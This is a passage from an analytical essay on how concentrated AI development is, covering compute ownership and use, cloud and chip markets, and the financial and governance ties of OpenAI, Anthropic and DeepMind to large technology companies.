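Some techniques also help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Researchers usually measure such gains while compute is growing, but compute would barely grow in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Past gains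 could therefore make such an explosion look more likely than it is.

Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure their progress often. In another invented example, a company triples the compute of its flagship model in a year. At the new scale, its old algorithms would need 3.3 times as much compute as the new ones to match the result. At the previous year's scale, they would need 2.5 times as much. But this applies to a company that already has a great deal of compute. A small group might try mixture of experts on a small model, see almost no benefit and give up on it.

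### Cheap training runs and expensive research

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than bigger training runs to the recent growth in AI capabilities. McCandlish made a similar point in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He added that progress might speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

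Renting chips helps a small group to some extent. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most Claude models of 2026 needed, would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A well-funded startup could pay for that without owning a data centre.

But the startup would also have to know what to train. The final run uses methods that a lab has already found by testing many others, and those tests also use compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. OpenAI's researchers seem to value it highly too. When the company asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked what share of their colleagues they would give up, the median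 was 40%. These hypothetical answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that a team would miss a given share of its compute more than the same share of its staff.

### Where small groups get their resources

Four former senior Google researchers founded Discovery Loop, the self-improvement startup. Google has supplied its compute from the start and is one of its backers, even though Discovery Loop is nominally the kind of small group that Yudkowsky's argument describes.

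Recursive Superintelligence is another startup working on AI that improves itself. The technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest huge seed rounds, the first large investments in new companies, went to startups focused on self-improving AI, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Money from investors can free a startup from depending on a single backer, but the startup will spend much of it on compute, mostly from large companies.

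Agents alone could cost a startup tens of millions of dollars a year, judging by OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at customer prices, and one in ten used at least $23,000. A startup with 50 researchers who each used the median amount for 250 days would spend $30 million a year. If they each used $23,000 a day, it would spend nearly $290 million. OpenAI pays less than customers do because it runs its own models.

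The startup would probably also get weaker agents, because frontier labs use models internally that they have not released. Mowshowitz points out that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rises when it includes those models. A startup that used open-weight models would not depend on a lab, but it would still need someone to supply the chips to run thousands of copies.

### When a small group could manage alone

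A small group can do without a large company if the missing piece is an algorithm that people can find and test on a few chips. Byrnes may be right that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has found it. A small group would also depend less on a large company if it could make up for a shortage of experiments with more thinking (a high elasticity of substitution). It would still need compute for its agents, unless they also became very cheap to run.

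The group needs a large supplier if good experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier models, or if compute and labour are strong complements. More agents would then help only until the group ran out of chips. The research that labs now automate seems closer to this case than to Byrnes's scenario, although the dispute over s makes it hard to say how much compute limits progress.

The supplier need not be Google, since a startup with cash can rent from another cloud company. The startup would probably need a supplier most just after a breakthrough, when it had a working method and wanted to run it on as many chips as possible. By then, its supplier might be running a competing project on the same kind of machines.

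## How concentrated is AI development?

Some parts of the AI industry are much more concentrated than others. Nvidia designs most AI chips and five companies own most of them, but the two companies with the best public models in November 2026 own very few. The case for one dominant company depends partly on who has chips to rent out.

### Designing and manufacturing chips

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as summarised in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Chips designed by Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share at 90% in 2023, but that figure covers only graphics chips, which exclude Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

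Shares of computing power also depend on the unit. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes the most detailed public estimates of AI computing power, counts chips in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit works best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. For inference, which means running a finished model for users, memory and the connections between chips can matter more.

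Epoch therefore introduced a second measure in 2026, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity by this measure grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 50% of the arithmetic but about 73% of the capacity for serving agents, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The new measure is rough too. When Epoch ran a real model on one Blackwell system, it got about half the predicted throughput.

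Even fewer companies can manufacture these chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes them for both Nvidia and Google, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) describes TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix as chokepoints. Google avoids paying Nvidia's prices by designing its own chips, but it still has to compete with Nvidia for capacity at TSMC's factories. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, argues that Nvidia reserved that capacity early and that Google is having trouble getting enough.

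Google has also begun to compete with Nvidia for outside customers. It gave a $3.2 billion guarantee to a data-centre project in western New York that will rent out computing power from Google's TPU chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Is Using Nvidia's Playbook to Build a Rival AI Chip Business*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that Google had only one significant outside customer for its TPUs, Anthropic. If Google finds more, chip design will become less concentrated, but Google, which already owns more AI chips than any other company, will become more powerful.

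### Renting out computers

Three companies hold most of the cloud market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined 61% was slightly less than the 63% that Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported for a year earlier. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points over the year, while Google's rose by three.

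These figures are only a rough guide to concentration in AI, because AI services make up about a third of the spending. Analysts also disagree about what to count as part of the market. The OECD brief puts the top three companies' combined market share at 74% in 2023, while Synergy's estimate for that year was 61%.

Smaller sellers are growing quickly. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, a French account of the same data, reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had 2% of the market. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had 3%. Anthropic rents most of its own compute but entered the top ten with 2%, presumably because Synergy counts selling access to a model as a cloud service.

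### Owning the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any of the four largest American owners.

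Companies rarely reveal how many chips they own, so Epoch starts from sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the process, which for Nvidia's chips has five main steps:

1. Estimate how many chips Nvidia sold from its revenue and average prices.
2. Divide the chips among customers. Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers bring in around half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each company's part. They put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of the data-centre business was about 21%.
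3. Correct for discounts. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 1.06 times as many chips as the average price suggests.
4. Compare the result with each company's capital spending. Epoch raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from 11% to about 13% for 2025 because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.
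5. Run the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, then report the middle result and the range that contains 90% of the results.

Two companies' estimated ranges can overlap even when it is fairly certain which one owns more chips. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch estimates, both companies probably own more than estimated, and the larger one stays ahead.

Epoch AI revises its estimates over time. One of its newsletters put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024. The two versions differ by several percentage points, but both show a rise.

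Smuggling makes China's share less certain than Google's. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The world total is about 20 million, so adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%. A newer Epoch estimate counts chips by where they end up, regardless of who owns them. It puts 72% of the compute shipped since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

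All the ownership shares are for the end of 2025, and they could already be out of date because the stock of chips is growing so fast. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the chips in it at the end of 2025 will make up less than 40% of the stock at the end of 2026.

### Calculating the concentration of ownership

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a company with 20% of a market adds four times as much to the index as one with 10%. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

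Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figure for each hyperscaler. The table uses 3.4 million for Microsoft's "just under 3.5 million", 1.05 million for Oracle's "just over 1 million", and 20 million for the world total.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% | 289 |
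| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.05 million | 5.3% | 28 |
| All five | 14.2 million | 71% | About 1,220 |

CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents and xAI about 550,000, which brings the index to roughly 1,250. That is moderately concentrated by the usual standard, and equivalent to eight companies of equal size. Nobody has a full breakdown of the remaining owners, but even if one company owned all the Chinese chips and every other unknown owner was as large as CoreWeave, the index would be only about 1,350.

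The same calculation gives just over 1,300 for the whole cloud market. Chip design is far more concentrated, because Nvidia's share of more than 60% contributes at least 3,600 points by itself.

The ownership index has several limitations. It counts all chips as if they were for rent, but Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025, and Google kept about half of its capacity for itself. A startup therefore had fewer potential suppliers than the index suggests. The index also treats the owners as independent, although most of them buy from Nvidia and all of them depend on a few manufacturers. It leaves out the shares that some owners hold in AI labs. Because it measures ownership, it also gives OpenAI and Anthropic almost no weight.

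### Using the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) concluded that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Smaller developers used some of the rest, as did other companies running open-weight models. A good deal went to the recommender systems that choose what people see on services like Instagram, and some went to models for images, biology and robotics.

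Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, replaced the earlier guesses with an estimate for each developer:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
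| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch based its figure for OpenAI on the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this into chips using the power that each type draws. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar answer. Google and Meta reveal much less about how they divide their chips among AI research, cloud customers and advertising, so the ranges for their labs are wide. Google DeepMind may have used more compute than OpenAI or considerably less.

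The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how many of the chips sold were already running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. Epoch's "less than half" is therefore likely but not certain. The estimates also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add up to another 5% of the world total.

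The index also depends heavily on whether the market includes the many other users of AI chips. Among the five frontier developers alone, it is about 2,200, well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market, though even five companies of equal size would score 2,000.

Epoch expects the frontier labs' share of the world's computing power to grow. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a deliberately simple example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power, and their combined amount quadruples every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. The labs would need enough money to keep growing at that rate.

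*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

### Developing models

Model development seems to be the most competitive part of the AI industry. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same 27 months, or by about half each year.

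The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, which consists of the cheapest model available each month at or above each level of quality. The number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight in three years. They include both large technology companies and newcomers from the United States and China. Most stay on the frontier for only a few months before a better or cheaper model displaces them.

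This is good evidence of competition on price, but not of eight companies at the forefront of AI. A cheap model of middling quality can be on the frontier if no equally good model costs less. Counting developers also gives a tiny company the same weight as OpenAI, and the OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to get. Falling prices don't always lower users' bills, either. The index measures the price per token, a short piece of text, and AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

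The OECD calls the market for models highly oligopolistic but is more worried about related markets. A company that supplies chips or cloud services and also makes models could give its own lab better access or lower prices, and could bundle its models with its other products. Models could keep improving and getting cheaper while this happened. The OECD says open-source development has offset some of the effects of concentration.

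Anthropic and OpenAI held the leading positions in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week after Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second to Fable 5.2 on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

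Small differences in these scores mean little. Epoch's current method estimates a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. The rankings also leave out the labs' unreleased models.

### Companies in several layers

A company with a modest share of each market can still have great influence if it operates in all of them. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) divided the industry into five layers: computing hardware, cloud infrastructure, data, models and applications. Using American companies' annual reports, they found that the largest AI firms worked in about two layers in 2000 and in three or more, on average, in recent years. Acquisitions and investments account for part of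 the expansion, though only a few firms work in all five layers.

This method shows where a company is active but not how well it does there. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* gives Nvidia and Apple as examples of firms in every layer, yet neither had a model near the top of the November rankings. TSMC, by contrast, is active mostly in one layer, but nearly all the other companies depend on it.

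Google is unusual because it is strong at almost every stage, from chips to models. This combination lets it keep chips for its own lab when supplies are short, or earn money from a rival lab that does better. The indexes for individual layers don't measure this combination. The breadth of Google's position supports the centrality claim better than its share of any one market, though it was not first in chips, cloud or models.

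### Paying for it all

The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Plans have since grown. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those four budgets alone total up to about $740 billion, though some of the money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

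By comparison, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. This is not equivalent to a hyperscaler's capital spending, because OpenAI is mostly paying rent for the year, while a hyperscaler is buying equipment that lasts for several. But renting lets OpenAI use a very large number of chips without finding the money to buy them all at once. For now, that money comes mostly from the hyperscalers, and Epoch points out that capital spending already takes up most of their operating profits.

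### Why owners stay ahead while the best model changes

A company that stops buying chips quickly loses much of its share of the world's stock. If Google had bought none for a year while that stock grew 2.6 times, its share would have fallen from 25% to under 10%. The large companies stay ahead because they can afford to keep buying. Their older businesses bring in money every year, and their size helps them borrow, get discounts and secure sites with enough electricity. New cloud companies like CoreWeave can grow very fast and still own only a few percent of the total.

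A lab can train a leading model without owning much hardware, because it can rent. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used, yet OpenAI may have had more to work with than Google DeepMind did. A specialised lab has fewer other businesses competing for its chips. Google DeepMind had to compete with Google's advertising business and cloud customers, both of which make money. At Meta, outside analysts estimated that recommender systems took about half the company's AI compute in mid-2025.

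Model quality also depends on things a large budget does not guarantee. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now costs, and three of them have had little success. Second Thoughts attributes Meta's disappointing results to dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. Unlike a company's stock of chips, good training methods also spread to rivals, as the Transformer did.

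The lead sometimes changes because of timing, since a lab's newest model competes with rivals' older ones and so often ranks first. Timing doesn't fully explain the rankings in November, when Anthropic's model stayed ahead of a slightly newer one from OpenAI. It is unclear whether the lead will keep changing so often, particularly if models come to do most of the work of developing their successors.

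Compute still limits who can compete. Anthropic used less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 and had the top-ranked model less than a year later, but it already had about a million H100-equivalents and was adding more quickly. None of the dozens of smaller developers in the OECD's count had a model in the top two. A lab seems to need an enormous amount of compute to reach that level, after which its methods and management have more effect on its rank. Chip owners can therefore influence which labs get that far, even if they don't have the best model. SpaceXAI used the least compute of the five developers in Epoch's table, and in 2026 its parent company began renting some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

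## Are OpenAI and Anthropic independent of the large technology companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, largely from companies that own stakes in the two labs and sell competing models. A lab can depend on such a company for money, compute and sales, and the company may also have voting rights that let it choose directors or block decisions. A lab can be independent in one of these respects and heavily dependent in another.

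None of these ties proves that a large company decides what a lab does. The best evidence of control would be a case where a lab changed a release, a price or a research plan because a backer demanded it.

### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind is the simplest case, because Google owns it outright. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it promised the founders the ethics board they had pushed for, but it never said publicly who sat on the board. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a structure used by non-profits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. The Journal also reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

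DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with when they asked for autonomy, because they had already sold the company and Google no longer needed their consent. DeepMind also lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Google supplied DeepMind's computers, and other Alphabet companies were almost its only customers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to form Google DeepMind, which now develops the Gemini models. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to settle who would be in charge before they took a large company's money.

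### How OpenAI came to need Microsoft

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to keep Google from controlling AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. By early 2018 Musk thought OpenAI alone had almost no chance against Google, and he proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla. That did not happen, and Musk left the board.

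OpenAI needed a large company's computers from the start. GeekWire, which read more than 200 documents from Musk's later lawsuit, found that OpenAI first ran its research on Amazon's cloud, which sold it $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft won OpenAI's business in 2016 with its own $50 million offer. A year later, Altman asked Microsoft for far more, to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the cost was too high, so OpenAI went to Google, the company it had hoped to beat, for the project's computing.

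Microsoft's executives were losing interest by then. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained in 2018 that OpenAI treated his company like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning graphics chips. He changed his mind after studying how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models, and in June 2019 he wrote that he was "very, very worried" about the gap. The next month Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, motivated partly by the same fear of Google that had helped to create OpenAI.

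The deal made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gave it a commercial licence to the lab's technology. OpenAI had set up a for-profit company under the non-profit and capped what its investors could earn. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, thought the cap was too high to matter much, and expected most of the money to come from selling OpenAI cloud services. Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

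Microsoft could veto some of OpenAI's major decisions, although it had no seat on the board. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed the investors' approval, including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so it could stop OpenAI from reorganising itself. The memo gave Microsoft no say over which models to train.

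Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in court in 2026 that Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it had given OpenAI machines that its own AI teams could have used. He called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. In an April 2022 email, he had recalled how IBM let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the operating system for its personal computer. Microsoft became the more powerful company, and Nadella did not want OpenAI to overtake Microsoft in the same way.

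### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Mira Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Fortune (2023) noted that none of the six directors had held a financial stake in the company. Nadella told Bloomberg that Microsoft would "definitely want some governance changes".

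Microsoft's ability to hire OpenAI's staff was more useful to it than votes. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, and the company estimated that taking on the whole team would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman. The directors still had the legal right to keep him out, but doing so would have left the lab with almost no staff.

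Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible new directors while he was negotiating his return. GeekWire later obtained the text messages with the names visible. Scott gave "a strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Nadella pointed out that another candidate, Bing Gordon, had ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later did.

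Nadella also testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his advice. The messages partly support him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the economist Larry Summers was too risky a choice, but Summers became a director. The episode shows that Microsoft screened candidates for the board of a lab it didn't control, but not that it chose the directors.

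### Changing the agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, and the non-profit's board would decide when that had happened. In principle, this let the non-profit keep the most important technology from its largest investor, but AGI is hard to define. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, which was whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

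In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. The reorganisation removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the non-profit a 26% stake, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft received about 27%. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

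OpenAI could not have changed its structure without Microsoft. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company's approval rights covered the change. As part of the settlement, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first.

The October agreement also changed what would happen if OpenAI announced AGI:

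- An independent panel of experts would have to verify the announcement.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

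OpenAI's board could no longer cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, simply by declaring that it had reached AGI. Six months later, the two companies also removed OpenAI's right to stop paying Microsoft once it reached AGI, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*. Under the amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a fixed total. The Information reports that the total is $38 billion.

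In exchange, OpenAI gained more freedom to sell its products. They still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to, but any cloud company can now offer them. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared might break the existing contract. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure.

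OpenAI has also found other backers. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion from a group that included Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, along with the Japanese investor SoftBank and several financial firms. By the end of July Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment for a roughly 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24% by September.

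The two companies nevertheless do more business with each other than ever. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September, compared with $24.1 billion in all of the previous financial year (Infobae, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre*, 2026). That was almost 11% of Microsoft's revenue. It was also more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of the money is rent for computers and how much is its share of OpenAI's revenue. Either way, a serious quarrel would now cost Microsoft a lot of money.

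### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that its leaders had betrayed the non-profit's mission and that Microsoft had helped them. According to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 reorganisation, so a victory could have reopened the question of who controls OpenAI.

In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the jury rejected the claim against Microsoft for the same reason. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal. The dismissal did not settle the separate question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when they raised money. It left the new structure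 in place, but the court did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon its purpose.

The lawsuit produced the best public record of how a large backer treats a lab. In a March 2018 email, Scott foresaw the dispute. He asked whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans, since he couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather so much talent for a closed, for-profit company. But the record is lopsided, because Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents to support his case.

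### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021. They accepted large investments from Amazon and Google but sold them non-voting shares. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Citing the final prospectus, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon then held 14.6% and Google 13.4%.

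Amazon has neither a director nor an observer on Anthropic's board, NDTV Profit reports. It holds notes that it could exchange for more shares. Exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but a cap on its ownership prevents that. Amazon can waive the cap but chose not to for the listing.

Anthropic's founders hold a single special share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder's ordinary shares add another 1.6%, according to a later Financial Express article, so together the founders have about 61% of these votes. But a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to be independent experts in fields such as AI safety and national security.

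Anthropic warns investors that this structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. OpenAI's crisis is a reason for some caution about what such arrangements can achieve. Its directors also had undisputed legal authority, but they lost the struggle because the staff could leave for jobs elsewhere.

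### Anthropic's money, compute and customers

Anthropic had received about $18 billion from Amazon and $23 billion from Google before the listing. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Further money from Google depends on performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Terms like these can affect a lab's plans without direct orders, because the lab knows in advance what it must do to receive the money.

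The listing gave Anthropic another source of money. It was due to raise $81.3 billion, more than Amazon and Google had invested in three years. But seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing power.

Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are much larger than these investments. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. An earlier filing put the minimum for Microsoft at $44.9 billion, which brings the total for the three companies to about $276 billion.

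Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google and Amazon average about $28 billion a year. It was already spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would spend that much anyway. The commitments would hurt if its sales fell or if a much better supplier appeared. Anthropic also has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. These deals make it less dependent on the three cloud providers but add to what it must pay in a bad year.

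Anthropic relies on the same cloud providers to find customers. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The share over the first nine months was 44%. Since revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, the share must have dropped to about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic may be getting better at selling directly, but one quarter is too little to show a trend.

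The cost of selling through partners may also be rising. Reuters calculated that cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of sales made through them in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion, while its sales through cloud providers came to about $7.8 billion. If the whole increase went to cloud providers, they kept more than a third of each dollar. But the fees also cover other partners, so the true share could be much lower.

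### The two labs compared

| Kind of dependence | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Low: the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | Low: the founders have most of the votes, and a trust elects most of the directors |
| Money | High, but from many backers, including Microsoft, Amazon and SoftBank | High before the listing, lower since |
| Compute | High: a $250 billion commitment to Azure, plus other suppliers | High: minimum commitments of about $276 billion to three clouds |
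| Sales channels | Moderate: ChatGPT reaches users directly, and any cloud can sell OpenAI's products | High: 44% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through three clouds |

OpenAI and Anthropic have protected themselves much better against large technology companies gaining voting control than against depending on them for supplies such as computing power. OpenAI is the more independent of the two in reaching customers, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without going through a cloud company.

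### Suppliers that are also rivals

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into these partnerships. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, wanted to know whether the investors demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusive deals in return for their money, according to Axios' *FTC chair's plan to stop tech monopolies before they happen* (2024).

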